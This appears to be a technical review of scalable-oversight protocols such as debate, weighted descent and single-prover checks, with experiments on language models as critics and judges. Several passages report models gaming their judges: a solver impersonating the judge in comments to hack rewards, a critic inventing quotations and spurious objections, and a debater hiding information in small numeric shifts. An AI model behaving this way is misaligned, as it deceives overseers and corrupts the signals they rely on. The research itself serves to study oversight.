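The proof uses the probability that the checker asks about each leaf. The checker asks at most m questions, so these probabilities add up to at most m. At each level of the tree, some sensitive block receives at most 1/ρ of the total probability on that level's sub-claims. Following these blocks down to the leaves gives a set of leaves that can overturn the top answer, and the checker asks about at least one of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. If the answers to those leaves change and the checker asks about none of them, it sees no difference.

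In the three-level tree with ρ = 66/17, ρ^d is about 58.5. A checker who always accepts true answers and accepts false ones at most 5% of the time needs at least 56 leaf judgements. The protocol uses 174, so a better one could reduce the number by at most a factor of about three.

Bob's predictions of human judgement count among the m questions, so a protocol can't avoid the bound by moving work from the judge to Bob. The bound assumes that all the leaves contain different questions and that human judgement is a black box. Li and colleagues think it implausible that a protocol could do without the black-box assumption, because that would essentially require reading the code behind human judgement. They suggest that a protocol might instead exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or her limited computing power.

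### A judge who is sometimes wrong

All of these calculations assume that the judge makes no mistakes. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. The proof for the weighted descent also treats judgements at the leaves this way, although the argument for limiting ρ was that human judgement is fuzzy.

Suppose 1% of leaf judgements are wrong, independently, and one loss is enough to reject Alice's answer. An honest Alice survives all 174 descents with probability 0.99^174, or about 17%, so the overseer rejects about 83% of true answers. The same happens if the judge is perfect but Alice gets 1% of the opened leaves wrong while her top answer is correct.

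A simple remedy is to ask two more people whenever the judge rules against Alice, and count the loss only if at least one of them agrees with the judge. If all three people's errors are independent, an honest Alice then fails only about 3.4% of the time, and 174 descents still catch a false answer about 95% of the time. Checking an honest Alice this way takes three or four extra judgements on average.

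Second opinions don't help when people make the same mistake about the same leaf. In that case, the overseer can reject an answer only if Alice loses too many descents. An honest Alice would lose 1% of them. An Alice with a false answer would lose at least about 2.7%, because the judge catches her on nearly all of the 1.7% of descents that reach a wrong answer and wrongly faults her on 1% of the rest. 174 descents are too few to tell these rates apart reliably. If the overseer rejected at four losses, it would reject about 10% of true answers and accept up to 31% of false ones. With 690 descents, about four times as many as a perfect judge would need, rejecting at 12 losses brings both error rates below 5%.

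Counting becomes much harder in deeper trees. At depth 5, a descent reaches a wrong answer only 0.11% of the time. If the judge errs 1% of the time, the overseer must distinguish an honest Alice's loss rate of 1% from a liar's 1.11%. That takes about 90,000 descents, compared with 2,641 for a perfect judge. The overseer also has to know the judge's error rate very precisely. If it were actually 1.2%, an honest Alice would lose more often than the overseer expects a liar to lose. And if Alice can choose sub-claims that people tend to misjudge in her favour, lying may not noticeably raise her loss rate.

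The 2023 protocol for judges who disagree averages many judgements of the disputed step, so no single odd verdict can decide the debate. But it tolerates small differences, and Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that Alice can shift many of her figures slightly, still win, and use the shifts to convey information the judge never asked about. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose an additional check for deviations that persist over several rounds, which gives the judge more work.

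Judge errors can also do lasting harm in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who learn from a long series of questions. After each debate, they see only the judge's verdict, never the true answer, and they know only a set of ways the judge might decide. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, its total number of mistakes stays fairly close to the number it would have made anyway plus the number of wrong answers it was given. In learning through debate, the total can grow with the product of those two numbers.

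For example, suppose the best learners would make at most 20 mistakes with a perfect judge, and the judge then misjudges 50 debates. If all the constants in the formula are 1, the ordinary bound is about 100 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which learning through debate leads to on the order of 20 × 50, or 1,000, mistakes, and they prove that a suitable strategy makes at most 16 times that many on average. These are worst cases with debaters who cooperate to learn, so they can't be used to predict a typical training run. They do show that a low error rate among judges doesn't guarantee a low error rate in the trained model.

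### A proof from one AI

In the weighted descent, Bob only solves a linear program and draws at random, so his role doesn't require a second powerful AI. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) do without an opponent altogether in *How to Avoid Debate*. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and proper incentives for both.

A single prover can't work for every computation that relies on human judgement. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient proof system covers all computations that use a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the box, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is ε-robust, meaning its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong.

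Their simplest protocol for this case has four steps:

1. The AI runs the whole computation and lists every question for human judgement along with the answer it predicts. It sends a hash of the list, which commits it to every entry.
2. It proves that the computation leads to the claimed result if one accepts the answers on the list. This part involves no human judgement, so a cryptographic method from 1992 can keep the proof very short.
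3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the AI reveals them.
4. People answer the revealed questions. The verifier accepts if all their answers match.

If at most a share ε of the answers on the list are wrong, the result is still correct. If more are wrong, the chance that all 2/ε random checks miss them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below e^(−2), or about 13.5%. With ε = 1%, the verifier needs 200 human judgements, whether the list has a thousand entries or a billion. About 300 would reduce the chance of missing a false result to 5%.

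Later questions may depend on earlier answers, as when a reviewer follows up on a suspicious clause, so a wrong answer can change which questions come next. The definition of robustness accounts for this by requiring the later questions to be recomputed after each change. The protocol relies on the hash, so an AI with enough computing power could break it. Chen and colleagues have other protocols that are safe against an AI with unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to do more work.

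### Polynomials instead of people

Their other condition is that the black box behaves like a polynomial of low degree. The verifier then needs to query it only once, even if a single wrong answer could change the result. The AI commits to two polynomials, G for the queries and F for the answers. The verifier picks a random point u, the AI reveals G(u) and F(u), and the verifier checks whether the box returns F(u) when given G(u).

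If any answer on the list is wrong, F differs from the polynomial that describes the correct answers. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. With a degree of a million and 2^128 possible points, the chance that the verifier happens to pick a point where they agree is at most about 1 in 3 × 10^32. As in the PCP theorem, the algebraic encoding makes a single error change almost every value in the record.

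This could work for a database, because there is a standard way to extend its entries to a polynomial. For human judgement, G(u) would almost certainly not be one of the original questions or any other meaningful question, so a person couldn't answer it. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

### Robustness and sensitivity compared

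Robustness is therefore the relevant condition for overseers who depend on people, and it gives an upper bound on ρ. If a computation with ℓ human judgements is ε-robust, every sensitive block contains more than εℓ judgements, so giving each judgement a weight of 1/(εℓ) satisfies Bob's rule. The weights add up to 1/ε, so ρ is at most 1/ε. Li and colleagues describe robustness as the single-step special case of their condition in which all the weights are equal.

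Unequal weights can save a lot of work. Suppose a conclusion needs one indispensable judgement and a majority of 999 others, and Alice says that all 1,000 are positive. A single wrong answer can change the result, so the computation isn't even 0.1%-robust. The single-prover protocol would therefore need at least 2,000 checks, more than there are judgements. With weights, ρ is 1 + 999/500, or about 3, and Bob opens the indispensable judgement a third of the time.

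The two approaches also differ in when they test the margin. Robustness is a condition on the true answers, and it must hold before the check begins. A plain majority vote over 99 papers fails this condition if 49 papers truly support the claim, because the AI needs to misreport only one. Random checks would probably miss it. In the weighted descent, Bob calculates ρ from Alice's report, so her claim of 50 papers would exceed the limit and she would lose at once.

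Suppose someone could guarantee that every vote in the three-level tree is at least 66 to 33. A false result would then need at least 17³ wrong leaves, or 0.5% of the total:

| Three-level tree with 99 sub-claims per step | Weighted descent | Single prover |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf judgements for a 95% chance of catching a false answer | 174 | 591 |
| Answers the AI supplies | 297 per descent, about 52,000 in all | all 970,299 leaves |
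| Opponent | calculates weights and draws lots | none |
| When the tree has to be fixed | while the debate goes on | before the check |

The single prover doesn't need an opponent, but it has to work out the whole tree. In the weighted descent, Alice can break the claim down as she goes, provided she knows the answers to the sub-claims without working through everything beneath them. Li and colleagues therefore consider the two frameworks incomparable.

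Chen and colleagues expect that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against random human error, but it doesn't solve the problem when a conclusion depends on every part, as with the legal contract from the 2023 paper, which Chen and colleagues also use as an example. If the contract has 1,000 passages and five people judge each, three wrong judgements about the same passage are enough to change the result. The task is then robust to only 2 wrong judgements in 5,000, so the protocol would need 5,000 checks. Asking more people about each passage wouldn't solve this, because wrong answers from just over half the people judging a single passage would still change the result.

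The verifier also needs a description of the computation, even if running it would take far too much work. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when people don't know how to carry out the task. They also haven't tested their protocols with real models, and they suggest future experiments to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough.

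## 2024 to 2026: what language models do as critics and judges

The catch rates that theorists proved in 2026 depend on the judge recognising a false leaf on reaching it. If an opponent chooses the path, the opponent must also be able to find that leaf. Language models can now play both roles, so researchers can measure how well these assumptions hold. In almost all of their experiments, the judge sees a complete answer and everything the debaters wrote about it. Only one of the studies below opened a single branch, and it didn't measure how often this exposed a false claim.

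### Flaws that the judge misses

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran debates on nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics and logic. Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro each defended one of two answers for three rounds. A weaker model, or another copy of the same one, then read the whole transcript and picked an answer. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser who had to defend an answer chosen at random. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

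These models are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. The researchers also read 24 transcripts in which their strongest judge had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't act on it.

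The other 12 debates used questions from a set designed to elicit common falsehoods from models. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer, much as dishonest debaters did in the physics trials. In two more debates, the honest debater argued badly, and in another two, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question.

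These counts show that a good opponent doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, but they don't show how often judges miss a flaw that a debater has named, because the researchers read only failed debates. The wrong solutions to the logic puzzles were made by reversing statements in correct ones, for example from "is" to "is not". A judge could check such a statement against the facts given in the puzzle. A judge who saw only the disputed step and those facts might have made fewer mistakes than one who had to follow the whole exchange, but the study didn't test this.

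### How often critics reject a wrong answer

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied a format in which no one is assigned an answer to defend. One model solves a problem, and another copy of it acts as a critic, which may agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model, the judge, then decides whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which involve inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The judge saw the problem, the whole answer and the whole transcript.

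The table shows how many wrong answers the critic and the judge accepted, as a percentage of all answers, right or wrong. The "All wrong" column gives the total they could have caught in the full debates.

| Critic / judge | All wrong | Accepted by critic | Judge, answer only | Judge, with solver's defence | Judge, with critic's first message | Judge, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 37.5 | 8.3 | 13.3 | 18.3 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
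| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 39.5 | 20.2 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 26.4 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 32.4 | 17.3 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 34.9 | 13.0 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 11.1 | 14.9 |

In the first three rows, the judge accepted wrong answers less often, by eight or nine percentage points, after hearing the critic's first message than after hearing only the solver's defence. Further rounds added almost nothing, and these judges reached the same verdict with or without them in 94% to 99% of cases. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and debate didn't help.

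In one comparison, Opus 4.5 as judge accepted fewer wrong answers when it saw only the answer than when it also had a critic. But without the critic it wrongly rejected correct solutions in 21% of all cases, against 0.8% with the critic's first message, so the critic still made it much more accurate overall.

The best critic in the table missed 22% of the wrong answers (8.3 of 37.5), and the worst missed 53%. Suppose an opponent chooses the path down a tree and picks the false sub-claim at each level as often as these critics rejected a wrong answer. In a conjunctive tree with five sub-claims per step and a depth of six, an opponent matching the best critic would reach the one false leaf about 22% of the time, and one matching the worst about 1%. A random descent reaches it once in 15,625 attempts, so even the worst opponent would be about 160 times more likely to reach it.

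That calculation is only an illustration, because a critic can reject a wrong answer without locating its flaw. The study counts a critic as right if it disagrees with a wrong answer, even when its reason is mistaken. Repeating the debate may not help either, since if a critic overlooks a flaw because it misunderstands the problem, another copy may well overlook it too.

### Where critics go wrong

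The transcripts suggest how an opponent might choose the wrong branch. In one grid puzzle, the solver's answer was correct, and the critic worked out the same rule and the same row of numbers. The critic then misread a 6 in the solver's row as a 7 and rejected the answer. When the solver quoted the row again, the critic still claimed that it contained a 7. In a programming task, a critic traced correct code by hand, left out an instruction that updated a counter, and concluded that the program failed.

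A single-path check could expose both mistakes if the judge looked at the row or ran the code. But if the same critics made such mistakes while examining a false answer, they would use up the only check by sending the judge to a correct leaf.

Critics mostly failed by accepting the solver's work too readily. Elasky and colleagues had another model classify the critics' reasoning, and in 85% to 100% of the cases where a critic endorsed a wrong answer, it classified the critic as having adopted the solver's framing. On the puzzles, for example, a critic would check whether the solver had applied its rule correctly without testing the rule itself on the new grid.

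This weakness matters for decomposition trees because the solver supplies the breakdown, and an opponent who accepts it will look for a false sub-claim even when the fault lies in the inference that joins the sub-claims. The people who judged Ought's claim trees about film reviews made a similar mistake. Even if the solver lists the inference as a separate sub-claim, the opponent still has to question it.

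### Judges who follow instead of checking

In another programming task, a gpt-oss critic correctly told the judge that the program printed the wrong result when the input n was 0, although it misstated what the program printed. The judge drew up a table of test cases, invented a special rule for n = 0 that the code didn't contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The judge already had the disputed case and could have settled it by tracing a few lines of code, so reaching the right leaf would not have been enough here unless the judge had also run the program.

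Elasky and colleagues distinguish between judges that do their own checking and those that only summarise the debate. In the three pairings that benefited from a critic, judges did their own checking in at least 97% of their correct verdicts after the critic's first message, and in at least 91% after a full debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A language model assigned these labels and no person checked a sample, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact rates.

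Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal are more sceptical about the successful judges in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update from June 2026. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the gap. The researchers still think the judge was probably mostly rubber-stamping the critic's view, even though its instructions were to verify the solution itself. That may be harmless as long as the critic is honest and well informed, but the theory relies on the judge to catch a critic that isn't.

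The update also adds mathematics problems. On these, the gpt-oss judge did better with a critic than with the solver's defence, but no better than when it saw the answer alone. A reader questioned the researchers' main measure, which averages separate scores for correct and wrong answers. This measure could favour a format simply because the format makes the judge less inclined to agree. The researchers then reported plain accuracy as well. For the first three pairs in the table, accuracy was between 7.6 and 10.9 percentage points higher in debate than with the solver's defence alone.

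The same reader objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the set-up looked more like an elaborate grader. That freedom limits what the experiments can show about a path chosen by an opponent who wins only by leading the judge to an error.

### When two models settle it themselves

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced adversarial debate with collaboration. They took 620 difficult questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. The models looked for the premise or step they disagreed about, which the paper calls the crux, and could change their answers instead of defending them to the end. Weak judges who then read the whole transcript were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate between fixed positions and 57.0% after reading two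 independent arguments. Without help, they were right about 20% of the time.

The debate figure is striking because a judge who picked between the two answers at random would have been right half the time. The collaborative result is also weaker than it looks, because a judge who always trusted the better of the two models would have been right 64.6% of the time on average. The collaborative procedure beat that rule for one pair of models and fell well short of it for the other.

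Once the models agreed, one of the weak judges adopted their answer in at least 99.5% of cases, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether that answer was correct. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are generally honest and warn of "agreement traps", in which the models settle on the same wrong answer. Searching for a crux resembles searching for the first disputed step in refereed delegation, except that the referee runs the disputed step, while the judge here usually receives only an answer the models agree on.

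A crux could still help a judge choose which branch to open. If two models disagree about only one sub-claim, the judge could examine that sub-claim without reading the rest. This would cover only errors the models disagree about, so the judge would still need random descent to check for errors they share.

### What training does to the two roles

All the results so far come from models that researchers prompted to debate. The original proposal was to train models on the game, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model this way on competition-style mathematics. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. One copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticised it. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, read both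 and decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the fraction of eight verdicts that called her answer correct, and Bob's was the remaining fraction.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to exploit the judge. She began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training she did so about 90% of the time. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice largely kept the accuracy she had gained:

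| Source of the reward | Alice's highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the known answer | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training. This supports using imperfect checks as a training signal, although the researchers measured the benefit of critiquing a whole solution, which may differ from the benefit of critiquing a single opened branch.

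Bob, the critic, also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments with no length limit on critiques, he wrote longer and longer texts and soon won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The researchers think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

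They contrast their result with concurrent experiments on easier mathematics problems. In those experiments, the solver also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. The solver's accuracy can therefore rise while the judge gets worse, and the judge's decline matters more to someone who wants to rely on its verdict about one particular answer.

The researchers also tested whether Bob or the judge was the weak point. When they rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, using the known answers, he learned to do it accurately. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Evidently Bob could recognise wrong answers but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge was hard to persuade or its feedback was too noisy.

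A judge confined to one leaf of a conjunctive tree might be easier to convince than the judge in these mathematics debates, because it would never have to look beyond the false leaf. In the debates, the judge has to decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right number. A judge who spots a flaw may therefore have to solve the problem from scratch. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes part of the advantage that debate has in theory.

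The experiments also show how a judge with a narrow view could be misled. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, although extra rounds had made no difference with the stronger judge. A judge who sees only one path would need a way to look up the exact words in dispute. In the reading tasks of the 2024 study, a program checked whether each quoted passage appeared in the text.

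Asking Alice to write her solutions in numbered steps of limited length didn't help either. Her accuracy peaked lower than it did without debate or numbered steps, then fell quickly. The researchers speculate that the format left her less capacity for the mathematics. This is only one attempt, but any scheme that needs a written tree has to account for that loss of accuracy.

### The experiment that opened one branch

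Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, came closest to the procedure in the theory. They trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long texts. At the end of the path, a stronger language model judged the leaf several times, and the majority verdict decided the outcome. The outcome therefore depended on a single branch, but the prover chose that branch, so the procedure used neither random descent nor an opponent's search.

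The models didn't learn to play the game. Most of the experiments used versions of Llama with one or three billion parameters, and a model with eight billion took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in the published transcript its probabilities were close to 50% at every level. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim above them, so even a correct verdict on the leaf could provide no evidence about the original answer.

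Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory are structurally mismatched with what training teaches a model, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence doesn't establish this. They list small models, shallow trees and noisy verdicts at the leaves among the limitations that probably contributed, and they trained the estimator to make accurate predictions, while the theory has it play against the prover for points. They also didn't build a set of arguments with hidden flaws. The experiment shows that a tree has to be coherent before anyone can learn from opening one of its branches, but it doesn't measure a catch rate or test obfuscation.

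### What a direct test would need

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project lists the empirical study of scalable oversight protocols among its research problems. A study of single-path checks could begin with trees in which the experimenters know whether every claim is true. They could take a correct tree, make one leaf false, and recompute the answers above it until the top answer is wrong too. Every step would still follow from the answers below it. The original tree would serve as a control, since a check that also rejects many sound arguments isn't useful.

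Guan and Hou recommend starting with leaves that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in a text, and measuring whether each sub-claim bears on the claim above it. They would add deep trees with hidden flaws only later. The judge would see the claims along the opened path and whatever it needs to decide the leaf, but nothing from the other branches. A second judge could read the entire transcript for comparison, to show whether the narrower view helps or hurts.

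The result should separate two events that current experiments combine. Let a be the chance that the path ends at a false leaf, h the chance that the judge then rejects it, and f the chance that the judge rejects a true leaf. The overseer rejects a false answer with probability

a·h + (1 − a)·f.

The second part isn't a real success, because the judge would reject a correct answer just as easily. Comparing methods only by how often they reject false answers would favor a judge that rejects answers indiscriminately.

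The choice of planted errors also affects the comparison. In a purely conjunctive tree, the weighted draw is the same as the uniform one, so the test needs trees in which some sub-claims matter more than others. The earlier example of a drug trial has one indispensable sub-claim and three about clinics, two of which have to hold. Suppose every claim in a tree of depth three breaks down this way, which gives 64 leaves, and Alice says that all of them are true. Suppose also that an opponent picks a false sub-claim 60% of the time at each level:

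| Where the errors are at each level | False leaves | Uniform draw | Weighted draw | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the indispensable sub-claim | 1 | 1.6% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| In two of the clinics | 8 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |

The percentages are values of a, the chance of reaching a false leaf. The weighted draw guarantees the same rate for both kinds of error, while the uniform draw is better for one and much worse for the other. A test with only the kind that favors the uniform draw would make the weights look harmful. Because the experimenters know where the errors are, they can calculate a for both random methods without running a model, and they have to measure it only for the opponent.

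The comparison should also be at equal cost. In the Gemini experiment by Elasky and colleagues, judging an existing answer cost about $0.06, and adding a critic's message raised this to about $0.13. In the first row of the table, four weighted draws would find the false leaf about 23% of the time, slightly more often than the opponent does in one attempt. The overseer should therefore draw at random if the opponent costs more than three extra leaf judgements. The opponent compares better with random drawing in deeper trees. In the conjunctive tree with 15,625 leaves, an opponent who is right 60% of the time at each level reaches the false leaf in 4.7% of attempts. Matching that rate would take about 750 random descents. The opponent also compares better when people judge the leaves, since their time may cost far more than the opponent's computation. A study should therefore report human judgements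 and computing costs separately.

To test for obfuscated arguments, the experimenters could ask the opponent whether each tree's top claim is false and which sub-claim is to blame. If the arguments were obfuscated, the opponent would answer the first question correctly but do no better than chance on the second. The experimenters could build obfuscated trees with Barnes and Christiano's recipe and compare them with trees containing ordinary planted errors. In some trials, they could tell the opponent where the error is. If the judge still accepted the false answer, a better search for the error wouldn't help.

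The same trees should be used again after training. Kenton and colleagues found that critics not trained alongside the solver did no better than no critic, or even worse, and that critics trained alongside it could work against the judge. A catch rate measured with prompted models may therefore rise or fall once both sides have been trained, and Alice may learn to place her errors where the judge is least likely to recognise them.
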